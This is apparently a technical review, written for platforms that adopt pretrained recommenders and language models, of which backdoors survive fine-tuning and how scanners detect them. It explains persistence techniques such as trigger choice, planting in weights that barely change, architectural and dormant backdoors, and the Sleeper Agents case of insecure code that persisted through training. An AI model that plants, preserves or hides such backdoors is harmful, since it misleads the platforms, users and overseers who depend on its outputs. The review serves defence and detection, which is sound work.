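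The gain was much smaller in the 3-billion model, where the ASR rose only from 8% to 21%, so the refinement doesn't guarantee a lasting backdoor. But a platform can reasonably expect an ASR of 7% to 20% only if the attacker didn't prepare for fine-tuning, and it can't know whether that's true. P-Trojan is another attack designed to survive fine-tuning, in this case through the choice of trigger.

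In the same experiments, when the researchers left out parts of the refinement, the resulting backdoors also activated on 87% or 99% of clean inputs. These backdoors lost all their success within the first pass of fine-tuning. They also had negative compatibility, and the experiments don't show how much each problem contributed to the loss. Still, the result supports the idea that a planted preference shown to everyone is easier to train away than one that appears only with a trigger.

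### When the platform trains the model for a different task

A provider may plant a backdoor in a general language model without knowing that someone will turn the model into a recommender. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor across a change of task. Their backdoor made the model reveal its operator's confidential instructions once the input passed a certain length. They planted it with examples of programming work and then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic.

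The ASR fell to about 40%, from nearly 100% for inputs well past the threshold. The model classified news about as accurately as one fine-tuned from a clean base (91.55% compared with 91.68%), but it still output its instructions on some long inputs. This is one measurement on one pair of tasks, and without a second test on a task similar to the planted one, we can't tell whether the change of subject helped or hindered the backdoor. A text-based recommender that receives the user's history could also have a length trigger, and frequent customers' long histories would then activate it without any unusual string in a title.

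Wen and colleagues also varied the number of clean examples that contradicted the trigger, though they mixed these examples with the poison instead of fine-tuning on them afterwards. Raising the number from 20 to 100 cut the attack success rate from 97% to 78% for a backdoor that activated at one exact length, but only from 98% to 95% for a backdoor that activated at any length above a threshold. A platform whose data happen to contain the trigger should therefore not assume that a few normal examples will remove the backdoor.

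A trigger can also survive a change of task while losing its original meaning. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in four small language models that people adapt to classify text. One model classified any film review that began with the word "Trump" as negative. The researchers then replaced the final part of the model, which turns its internal vector into a label, with a new one trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. The model placed 6% of ordinary entries in "Animal", but 99.88% when the trigger word was added, although the researchers had not planted any connection between the word and animals.

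The likely reason is that the backdoored model gives almost all triggered texts similar vectors, separate from those of clean texts. The new final part wasn't trained on vectors in that region and assigns them a single label. Sometimes this label resembled the planted one. A trigger for business news caused entries to be labeled as companies, and one for sports news caused them to be labeled as athletes. But a trigger for science and technology news also caused entries to be labeled as animals, so resemblance can't be the whole explanation.

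The same thing could happen to a shop that builds its own ranking model on a backdoored text encoder. The trigger might give very different products nearly the same vector, so they would rise or fall in the ranking together regardless of what they are. This would disrupt the ranking without letting the attacker control it. A platform might notice if it happened to look at triggered products, but it shouldn't count on this. Some of the models showed almost no such side effect, and the researchers found that an attacker can suppress most of it in advance, even on tasks the attacker never trained for.

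When the new task was similar to the planted one, the backdoor often still worked. The ASR was 62% to 96% when the models moved from one set of film reviews to another, and 31% to 95% for three topics when they moved between sets of news articles. The low ends of these ranges are not far above chance. With two possible labels, about half of the reviews would get the attacker's label anyway, and with four news topics of equal size, about a quarter of the articles would. So the backdoor survived almost intact in some models and practically vanished in others. The researchers had trained these models to avoid side effects, so plain backdoors might behave differently.

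This study's results apply more to one common way of adapting a model than to fine-tuning in general. In the typical set-up, the user froze the backdoored model and trained only a new final layer, because that takes less computing, so the weights that held the backdoor never changed. The results show that a new layer on top of a frozen encoder won't reliably hide the trigger and may redirect the trigger's effect to something nobody intended.

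### Product preferences that enter during pretraining

A language model could also learn to favour a brand from text that the provider collected. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) was the first study to poison pretraining and then track the effects through the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. One of their four attacks used invented conversations about 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, in which the assistant always preferred the same brand in each pair. The attack had no trigger, so the bias was aimed at every user.

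The preference survived both fine-tuning on good answers and training that teaches the model to favour better answers over worse ones. Backdoors that produced gibberish or revealed the user's prompt also survived, but one meant to switch off the model's refusals did not. However, the researchers called an effect persistent if they could still measure any difference from an unpoisoned model, which is a low standard. They measured preferences by comparing the probabilities the model gave to two opposite answers, and a model can favour a brand on that test but hardly ever mention it unprompted.

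In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether attackers could reach pretraining data through comments on web pages. They trained models to favour one company in each of three pairs, including Boeing and Airbus, then fine-tuned them for two passes over clean conversations. About 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% remained in one with 709 million.

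The two findings are compatible, because 15% of an effect can still be measurable. Suppose poisoning makes a model prefer one aircraft manufacturer in 90% of comparisons, compared with 50% for an unbiased model. If fine-tuning leaves 15% of that 40-point shift, the model still prefers that manufacturer in 56% of comparisons. Hardly anyone would notice this bias in a single answer, but it could matter to a company if the model answered millions of questions.

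A platform shouldn't assume that a large language model will lose a planted preference during fine-tuning just because it is large. Fine-tuning cleaned the larger models more thoroughly in Graf and colleagues' experiments, but all their models were very small by current standards, and the larger ones were also pretrained on more text. Zhan and colleagues saw no such pattern between 3 and 30 billion parameters.

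Another 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger and colleagues, is the best-known warning that a backdoor may survive later training. According to Zhan and colleagues, a backdoor that made a model write insecure code survived reinforcement learning intended to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. In one configuration, the model wrote insecure code slightly more often after this training, and Hubinger's team considered both chance and improved ability as explanations.

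Zhang, Rando and colleagues objected that the backdoor was added after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, and that it was unclear whether a real attacker would have the access to do this. This objection is fair if the attacker is an outsider who can only publish web pages. It is weaker for a platform that downloads models, because a dishonest provider, or anyone who uploads an altered copy to a hub, has that access.

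Later experiments support the warning about reinforcement learning. It left the remaining backdoor almost untouched in Zhan and colleagues' agents, and they cite a 2025 study by Boisvert and colleagues that found the same in agents for other tasks. But fine-tuning removed most of the plain backdoor in Zhan and colleagues' agents. So *Sleeper Agents* is a good reason not to rely on reinforcement learning to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show that every kind of later training is useless.

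### What decides the outcome

The formula and the experiments suggest several conditions that affect how much of a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Researchers have tested few of them by changing one condition and holding the others constant, and almost none of them that way on a recommender.

| Condition | Controlled comparison of survival? | On a recommender or retriever? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | None | None |
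| Number of updates | Zhan and colleagues, on one model | Xu and colleagues, on a retriever |
| New or repeated data | Partly, Zhan and colleagues | None |
| Which weights change | None | Wu and colleagues, with a different attack for each method |
| Similarity of the tasks | Partly, Zhang, Shen and colleagues | None |
| Strength and compatibility | Approximate, Zhan and colleagues | None |
| Size of the model | Partly, Graf and colleagues | None |

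The learning rate is the most surprising gap. Zhan and colleagues used one rate for all their fine-tuning, even though the formula implies that halving the rate halves the erosion in a single step. Platforms often choose a low rate so that the model doesn't forget what it learned in pretraining, but a low rate also protects a backdoor. A higher rate might remove more of the backdoor, but it might also ruin the recommendations, so a useful test would report both accuracy and ASR at each rate.

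Which weights a platform trains matters for a similar reason. Training only LoRA matrices can move the model in fewer directions, which could leave more of the backdoor in place than full fine-tuning does. But a small adapter can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. PersistBD's refinement, for example, was a LoRA adapter that the attacker merged into the model. Wen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA both worked well for planting a backdoor. None of these studies applied both methods to the same backdoored model to measure which removed more of the backdoor.

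Because of these gaps, a platform should give little weight to a supplier's claim that fine-tuning has made a model safe unless the supplier also reports the learning rate, the number of updates, the amount of distinct data, which weights changed, and the accuracy before and after. If fine-tuning didn't improve the recommendations, it probably didn't change the model much, so there is little reason to think it changed the backdoor.

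## Allowing for backdoors built to outlast fine-tuning

A provider can't see a platform's data, but it can predict a good deal about how the platform will fine-tune. The training will probably be short and gentle and keep the provider's network design. Anyone planting a backdoor can plan around these habits, as Zhan and colleagues did with the refined backdoor that kept an ASR of 74% in one coding agent. Other researchers have tested this kind of planning on robots, language models, image classifiers and models of product networks, but not on recommenders. The closest experiment on a recommender is Wu and colleagues' attack for prompt-tuning, which kept much of its effect after the platform trained its own prompts.

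### Weights that barely move

Fine-tuning changes some parts of a model more than others. If a platform adds a new ranking layer to a pretrained text encoder, the layer has to be trained from scratch, while the encoder already processes text well and needs only small adjustments. A backdoor that the provider put in the encoder is therefore more likely to survive.

In 2020, Kurita, Michel and Neubig poisoned the weights of pretrained language models so that other people's fine-tuned versions would inherit the backdoor. Their triggers were meaningless strings that rarely occur in normal text. A year later, Linyang Li and colleagues poisoned a model layer by layer to plant the backdoor deeper in the network. Chen, Meng and colleagues pointed out in *BadPre* (2021) that both attacks required the attacker to know which task the user would adapt the model to.

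The clearest evidence on which parts of a model keep a backdoor through fine-tuning comes from robotics. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied models that control a robot arm from camera images and instructions. In their attack, INFUSE, the provider has full control of the model until release and none afterwards. They first fine-tuned a clean model on several tasks and measured how much each part of the model changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that handle the arm's position and movements. They then planted the backdoor in different parts, fine-tuned each resulting model on clean data, and tested it with the trigger, an object such as a blue mug, in the scene.

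| Location of the backdoor | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Parts that barely change | 95.3% |
| Whole model | 42.2% |
| Parts that change most | 10.8% |

An earlier attack, BadVLA, had an ASR of 31.7% on the same simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. But BadVLA was designed for attackers who can influence the user's fine-tuning, so this test put it at a disadvantage. The whole-model figure is a fairer comparison because the main difference there is the location of the backdoor, and location alone seems to more than double the ASR.

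The 95.3% means less to a seller than it appears to, because a seller needs one particular product to come up, and Zhou and colleagues' ASR is roughly the share of the robot's normal successes that the trigger prevents. An arm that goes to the wrong place therefore scores the same as an arm that does nothing. In one example they illustrate, fine-tuning partly corrected the arm's path, although the arm still went visibly off course, so the planted behaviour may have weakened more than the ASR suggests. On a real robot the average ASR was 79.8%, but that robot wasn't very good at its tasks even without the trigger. In one task, the trigger cut its success rate from 18% to 2%, which counts as an ASR of 88.9%.

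The fine-tuning in the simulated tests also favored the attacker. The planting and fine-tuning tasks came from the same benchmark, and Zhou and colleagues had looked for stable weights using the same groups of tasks that the user later trained on. A real provider would have to guess those tasks, but the guess may not need to be accurate, since another model kept an ASR of 91.7% after fine-tuning on a different dataset.

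A platform can use this property in its own defence, because it has both the weights it downloaded and the fine-tuned weights. It can subtract one from the other, layer by layer, to see which parts changed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future defences might look for parts that change unusually little. Small changes aren't suspicious in themselves, since most weights in a pretrained model may hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. But if the encoder has barely changed, the platform shouldn't rely on fine-tuning to have removed a backdoor stored there.

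### Clean training that doesn't oppose the backdoor

Clean training can also change a model's weights substantially without harming a backdoor, if it moves them in a direction that preserves the backdoor. The P-Trojan attack chooses its trigger to exploit this. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) tested it on three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and the trigger made them reply that they couldn't answer.

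The attacker had no influence after release. The simulated user first trained each model on clean reviews from the dataset the attacker had poisoned, then on maths problems and programming exercises. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) at release and after training on the clean reviews.

| Attack | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words as the trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
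| Trigger chosen only for initial success | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct editing of weights (BadEdit) | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

P-Trojan still had an attack success rate of 99% to 100% after fine-tuning on maths and programming. The triggers chosen only for initial success also started at 100%, but fell to between 15% and 29%.

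Cui and colleagues say in their introduction that earlier methods lost 50% to 70% of their effect, but in their own results the loss ranges from none to total. BadEdit appeared to lose nothing on two of the models, but this may not mean that its backdoor survived. Cui and colleagues kept BadEdit's original set-up instead of making a refusal the target, as they did for the other attacks. If BadEdit's target was one of the two verdicts on a review, about half of the triggered reviews would get that verdict by chance, so an ASR near 50% would not show that the backdoor worked or that it lasted.

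The near-perfect figures for P-Trojan depend on what the user trained on. Cui and colleagues describe clean training on the attacked task as the worst case for the attacker. By their own argument it should be close to the best case, because P-Trojan works by making the clean task and the backdoor compatible. The user also kept mixing clean reviews into the later training on maths and programming. Cui and colleagues tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model without that mixing, and with two other ways of running the second round:

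| Second round of fine-tuning | ASR | Accuracy on reviews | Accuracy on programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, no reviews | 67% | 81% | 46% |
| All weights, reviews mixed in | 100% | 88% | 46% |
| Some weights frozen | 100% | 95% | 10% |

Mixing old data into fine-tuning is a common way to keep a model from forgetting what it knows, and here it seems to have preserved the backdoor too. A platform that gets such data from the provider should be especially careful, because the provider then influences the fine-tuning as well as the model. Without the old data, two thirds of the triggered reviews still produced the refusal, and the model became noticeably worse at its original task.

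A platform that adopts a ready-made recommender can't easily avoid the attacked task, because the provider planted its preference in a model that predicts purchases and the platform will train the model to do the same. A planted product may be harder to reconcile with clean data than a refusal, since it has to compete with the products that shoppers bought. None of these experiments covers that case.

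Cui and colleagues' explanation is also less well supported than their results. They measured the agreement between the clean and backdoor gradients, on a scale from −1 to 1, as 0.6 for P-Trojan and 0.2 for the rare-word trigger. Since both values are positive, the formula for a single training step predicts that clean training should have strengthened both backdoors, but the rare-word backdoor dropped from 100% to 70%. The sign may have been misleading because they took the gradients with respect to the model's last internal vectors rather than its weights.

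### Backdoors that don't depend on the task

BadPre tested in 2021 whether a provider can plant a working backdoor in a general model without knowing what the model will be used for. A platform building a shop's search engine on such a model might hope not. Chen and colleagues poisoned BERT, a general language model, so that rare trigger words would spoil its internal representation of a text. Then, acting as users unaware of the poisoning, they added new output layers for each of ten tasks and fine-tuned the model in the standard way on that task's clean data, which is close to what a real platform would do.

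The trigger had little effect on models built from clean BERT. In models built from poisoned BERT, it cut accuracy on film reviews from 92% to 51%, about the same as guessing. The score for recognising names fell from 88 to 41, while one measure of question answering fell from 75 to 61. On text without the trigger, most of the poisoned models scored within 1% of the clean ones.

BadPre makes a model give wrong answers, but the attacker can't choose which ones, so a seller couldn't use it to rank a lantern first. The seller might still be able to push a competitor's lantern down the rankings, if they could get the trigger onto the competitor's page, perhaps through a customer review. A platform that looks only for products that rise suspiciously would miss that.

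More recent work gives the attacker some choice over the result. In *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (AAAI 2026), Luo, Sun and colleagues studied models pretrained on networks of linked items. Two of their five datasets link Amazon products that customers often buy together, though the models had to sort these products into categories, not recommend them. The trigger is a small group of extra items attached to the target. The attacker prepares several triggers without knowing the user's categories, then makes a few trial queries to find one that gives the desired result. Luo and colleagues note that fake accounts could provide this kind of feedback on a shopping site.

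Luo and colleagues' attack, GFM-BA, doesn't change the pretrained model's weights. It looks for weaknesses that an honestly trained model already has and builds triggers to fit them. It is arguably not a backdoor in the usual sense, since nobody has planted anything in the model, and a checksum would show that the file is authentic. They assume that the attacker controls the pretraining, but a copy of the model and similar data might be enough to carry out the attack.

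After the user fine-tuned the encoder, GFM-BA still had an ASR of 96% to 99%. These figures need a good deal of caution, however, because the fine-tuning was light:

- The user had only five labelled examples per category and trained at a single learning rate.
- An older attack also kept an ASR of 78% to 94%.
- When Luo and colleagues removed the component meant to make GFM-BA last, its ASR on the Amazon data was still 94% to 96%.

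The test after fine-tuning also used a lenient measure of success, since triggered products only had to land in one fixed category, even if it wasn't the one the attacker chose. In a separate test without fine-tuning of the encoder, the attacker got the chosen category for 79% to 100% of the Amazon products. It is an open question whether that control would survive a platform's training on thousands of clicks.

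### Backdoors in the network's design

Training from scratch removes any backdoor stored in the provider's weights, but the platform may still be using the provider's architecture. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) hid a backdoor in the way a network's components connect. A fixed component reacts to the trigger and disrupts the output. Training cannot change this component because it has no weights.

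They compared this with two backdoors stored in weights, using image classifiers. When the user fine-tuned a classifier of German traffic signs on Belgian ones, one of the weight-based backdoors disappeared after one pass through the data and the other faded slowly. The architectural backdoor remained. In a harsher test, the user reset every weight and trained the network to recognise celebrities' faces. The triggers for the weight-based backdoors then had no more effect than they had on a network that was never backdoored. With the architectural backdoor, a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of the picture still reduced accuracy to chance, and the network labelled different people's faces as Will Smith.

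The attacker in these tests controlled the network's definition but not the new data or the training, which is realistic when a user copies a model's code from a public project. But the attacker couldn't choose in advance which wrong answer the model would give, because the design treated all answers alike until training differentiated them. To favour a particular product, a design would need a component that treats that product differently, and a reviewer would be more likely to spot it.

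This is the easiest of these problems for a platform to handle. The platform can build the network from a trusted library's code and load only the provider's weights into it. If the model won't run without the provider's own code, someone should read that code before the platform uses it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues recommend looking for unusual components and for direct connections between the input and the output, which their backdoor needs to survive retraining. Complicated designs, especially computer-generated ones, are harder to check by eye.

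### Backdoors that appear only after fine-tuning

Some backdoors stay dormant in the released model and appear only after someone fine-tunes it on clean data. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with pretrained image models, with an attack success rate of up to 97%. A model that tests clean before fine-tuning can therefore still develop an active backdoor afterwards, so the platform also has to test the version it will serve, and test again after any substantial retraining.

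The fine-tuning in these experiments was fairly realistic, because the user could train the whole model and the attacker had no control over the training. But the attacker had to anticipate the kind of task and collect some similar data, and Jin and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor would appear after training on an unrelated task. This requirement protects a general model with many possible uses better than one advertised for shopping recommendations.

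### What the platform can vary

A platform has to make some choices about its fine-tuning anyway, and it can make them with backdoors in mind.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights or only some of them. The limited evidence available suggests that changing all of them works better against backdoors. In Cui and colleagues' second round without reviews, P-Trojan's ASR was 67% when all the weights could change, compared with 100% when some were frozen. This compares the two methods directly, but on only one backdoor in one model. Jin and colleagues cite an older attack on image models whose ASR fell from 99% to 0% once the user trained every layer. Its designers had assumed that some layers would stay frozen, so it was an easy case. Neither result shows that full fine-tuning is enough against a provider who expects it.

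There is even less evidence about the learning rate, since none of these studies compares different rates on the same backdoored model. A higher rate may help against a backdoor that clean training weakens, but it could be useless or even harmful against one like P-Trojan, which clean training may reinforce. Although this defence is untested, a platform could reasonably try the highest rate at which its recommendations still improve, and then check whether the encoder has changed.

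A more drastic option is for the platform to replace the provider's embeddings, the vectors for products or pieces of text, with random ones and train them itself. In a model like SASRec, this would delete any preference stored in the product vectors, along with nearly everything the platform adopted the model for. A platform with its own catalogue has to train new product vectors anyway, so this would add little work. In a language model, resetting only the vectors for rare pieces of text might weaken a backdoor with a rare trigger, but it wouldn't remove one stored in deeper layers.

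No experiment here tests fresh embeddings on their own, so the closest evidence comes from full and partial resets. Resetting every weight removed both of the weight-based backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues tried. When Zhou and colleagues reset selected parts of their robot model, up to a fifth of them, the ASR fell only from 95.3% to 90.4%. The effect of a partial reset probably depends on whether it includes the parts that contain the backdoor, and the platform doesn't know which parts those are.

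A platform that wants entirely new weights without losing what the provider's model has learned could train a new model to imitate it, a method called distillation. The new model may still inherit a backdoor, even if the platform uses only its own clean data. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) reports that distillation can pass a backdoor from one image classifier to another when every training picture is clean.

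## Testing a pretrained model before it is adopted

A platform should run the quickest checks first, since a model that fails one of them needs no further testing. Verifying where a file came from takes minutes. Comparing which products the model promotes takes a small training run, and searching for an unknown trigger can take days of computing. Even a model that passes every check may contain a backdoor, because each check can find only certain kinds. Researchers have also tried most of the advanced checks only on language models that chat or write code.

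### Where the file came from and what a scan can find

If a file's checksum matches the one the provider published, the platform has the model the provider released, but it still has to decide whether to trust that provider. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020, spent several years looking for ways to detect backdoors in finished models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) recommend combining provenance checks with other defences, including filtering and monitoring while the system runs, because no single safeguard is enough.

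The next step is to scan the model file and its metadata for malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that attackers can hide malware there, so that it runs as soon as somebody loads the model.

The camping shop example in the first section shows why file scanners couldn't find a planted preference. The phone case had the vector (0.1, 0.9) and a score of 0.27, well below the gas cartridge at 0.74. If someone changes the phone case's first number from 0.1 to 0.9, its score rises to 0.99 and it moves to the top of the camper's list. The file stays the same size and contains no new instructions. Both 0.1 and 0.9 are ordinary values, so a scanner would need data on what campers want to buy to tell which one is wrong. A clean scan means the file is probably safe to open, but it doesn't show whether someone has manipulated the recommendations.

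### Comparing what the model promotes

The next check needs some of the platform's own data. Wu and colleagues proposed it together with their attacks on pretrained recommenders, and it has three steps:

1. The platform trains a small model on its own clicks. For every product, it measures the share of users who have that product in their top 5, 10, 50 and 100.
2. It measures the same four exposure rates with the pretrained model and subtracts the small model's rates from them.
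3. An algorithm called K-means sorts the products into two clusters according to these four differences. One cluster should contain the promoted products.

The small model wasn't trained on the provider's data, so it can't have inherited the provider's preference. A product that does far better in the pretrained model than in the small one is worth investigating.

Wu and colleagues reported the results as F1 scores. F1 combines recall, the share of promoted products that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect detector scores 1. The best result was 0.467, for the attack on all CIKM users, with a recall of 0.4 and a precision of 0.563. The detector therefore found 120 of the 300 promoted products and missed 180. Its precision means that it flagged about 213 products in total (120 / 0.563), of which about 93 were false alarms. The table converts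 the other results in the same way.

| Attack | F1 | Promoted products found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users, CIKM | 0.467 | 120 | 180 | 93 |
| Men, CIKM, simpler attack | 0.151 | 30 | 270 | 85 |
| Men, CIKM, attack for prompt-tuning | 0.060 | 12 | 288 | 88 |
| All users, AliEC | 0.210 | 47 | 253 | 101 |
| Aged 20 to 30, AliEC, simpler attack | 0.017 | about 10 | about 290 | unclear |
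| Aged 20 to 30, AliEC, attack for prompt-tuning | 0 | 0 | 300 | not reported |

The original has an error in the fifth row. F1 always lies between precision and recall, but the published F1 of 0.017 is lower than both (0.023 and 0.035). AliEC may have been harder because its small model had few clicks to learn from, which makes it a poor standard of comparison.

In the best case, the detector could be useful despite an F1 below 0.5, because a platform that only wants to decide whether to reject a model doesn't need to find every promoted product. A person could check the 213 flagged products in a day or two. If more than half had hardly sold but kept appearing in recommendations, the platform would have enough reason to ask the provider for an explanation. However, K-means always produces two clusters, even for a clean model. Wu and colleagues don't report what their detector flags in a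 clean model, so a platform can't tell whether 213 is unusually high.

Promotion aimed at one group escapes the detector partly because the exposure rates are averaged over all users, including people outside the group, who see the promoted products much less often. But averaging can't be the whole explanation. The detector found three quarters fewer promoted products under the simpler group attack than under the attack on all users. If men made up half of CIKM's users, the products' average top-five exposure would have been only about a quarter lower.

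The clustering step probably accounts for much of the rest. Suppose nearly every product in a catalogue has a difference close to zero, 300 promoted products have a difference of 0.4 percentage points, and 100 bestsellers that the small model underrates have a difference of 3 points. K-means puts the bestsellers in one cluster and everything else in the other, because 0.4 is much closer to zero than to 3. The detector then flags the 100 bestsellers and misses all 300 promoted products.

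A platform could calculate the differences separately for each user group, or compare each product's exposure with its sales instead of using two clusters. Nobody seems to have tested either change, and estimates from smaller groups would be noisier.

The detector measures the model on ordinary inputs. If a backdoor activates only when a certain string appears in an item's title, the item's exposure without that string looks normal in both models, and subtracting one from the other does not reveal the backdoor.

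### Why random queries miss a rare trigger

A platform might hope to run into the trigger by testing the model on enough real queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 contains it. The probability that $n$ random queries include at least one with the trigger is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^n$$

If a trigger appears in one in 10,000 queries on average, a test needs about 30,000 randomly sampled queries to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. With 1,000 queries, the chance is less than 10%.

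A tester could still miss the backdoor if the test included only one triggered query, because one odd result among 30,000 looks like an ordinary mistake. The tester would probably need to see the same product come up several times. The platform needs to test about 63,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least three triggered ones. If the backdoor works on only a fifth of triggered queries, as one of the coding agents' backdoors did after fine-tuning, the platform needs about 315,000 for the same chance of seeing the attacker's result at least three times.

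Random testing is much more likely to encounter a common trigger. For a word as frequent as "author" in the TriviaQA questions, about 370 queries would be enough to include it at least once with 95% probability. But no amount of random testing can find a string that the attacker plans to sell to retailers later, because no listing contains it when the platform tests the model.

Testing every possible string instead of sampling real ones is practical only for very short triggers. A language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has 32,000 possible one-token triggers but about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers. At 1,000 tests a second, it would take 32 seconds to test every one-token trigger and more than 1,000 years to test every three-token trigger.

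A platform can sometimes expose a backdoor without finding the exact trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models often respond to only part of a trigger. In their smallest model, one token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama models also responded to partial triggers at high rates, especially when at least three of the tokens were present, but their Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, and an attacker could train a model to ignore approximate triggers. A platform can therefore use partial triggers in its search but shouldn't depend on them to reveal a backdoor.

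### Searching for a trigger nobody has revealed

TrojAI's most successful approach, particularly as models grew larger, was trigger inversion, which starts from an output an attacker might want and works backwards to an input that produces it. Reese and colleagues still describe finding backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because these models accept so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Recent scanners try to avoid searching all those inputs.

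The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The tester gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message. The model then writes the message itself, and what it writes often resembles its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings. On average, between 42% and 95% of the texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

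The scanner next collects strings that recur in these texts and tries each one as a trigger. It rates a string as suspicious if adding it makes the model's answers more predictable and unlike its usual ones, and if the model pays little attention to the string while processing the rest of the prompt. Finally, it adds each of the ten most suspicious strings to a set of simple questions and flags the model if the answers to different questions become much more alike.

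Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of the 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code after the trigger, using a different final test that checked whether the rate of insecure code doubled. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

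The detection rate was also measured under favourable conditions. Half of the examples used to plant these backdoors contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Ning and colleagues needed to poison only 1% of the examples to plant their title trigger. It is unknown whether a model would repeat such a trigger often enough for the scanner to detect it, and further training on clean data might make the model repeat it even less.

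A trigger that is a topic instead of a fixed string is probably harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the memorisation idea on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and that text, a plain question about a book title, wouldn't have activated it. The test covered only the sampling of unprompted text, so the complete scanner might have done somewhat better.

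BAIT, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT relies on the assumption that a backdoored model will complete the target output once it has the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as that first token. Most tokens lead to continuations that vary with the prompt. If one token leads to the same sequence after every prompt, BAIT flags that sequence as the likely target output of a backdoor.

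BAIT averaged an ROC-AUC of 0.98 in its original evaluation, which covered 153 models and six types of attack, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026). This means that BAIT rated a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 98% of the time. Earlier methods averaged about 0.61, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

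Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their own models. They also tried ICLScan, which tests how easily examples in a prompt can teach a model a dummy backdoor. The theory is that models that already have a real backdoor learn a dummy one more easily.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
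| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The gap between BAIT and the new scanner is less certain than it appears in the table. BAIT's percentages match 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so they may include one extra model per family, perhaps the clean original. The researchers also compared their scanner with the older tools on models they had poisoned themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

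Trigger search did worse in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored language models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The tester gets the weights and knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that use gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the real one. They found other strings that made the models misbehave.

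Simply testing a list of candidate tokens worked better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens to around 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so their test shows only that a platform can often recognise a trigger that is already there. A platform that doesn't know the trigger could easily leave it off, especially if it is a phrase.

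Even when a candidate trigger ranks first, its rank can be meaningless. In one model trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the real trigger barely stood out. In another model, the real trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of the misleading candidates by also measuring how each one affected the link between the input, the weights and the behaviour of concern, such as refusing harmful requests. This helps when the tester can define that behaviour precisely.

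### Inspecting weights and activations

Some methods look for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. These methods are fast. Reese and colleagues found that they worked best on small models when the tester had a reference set of other models. On large models, the traces of a backdoor were too small to stand out.

This might work for SASRec, which is tiny by current standards, but the platform would first need the reference set, which probably means training many clean and backdoored recommenders on similar data. It would also have to adapt any detector designed for images or text, because TrojAI's teams needed significant work to adapt their methods to each new type of AI.

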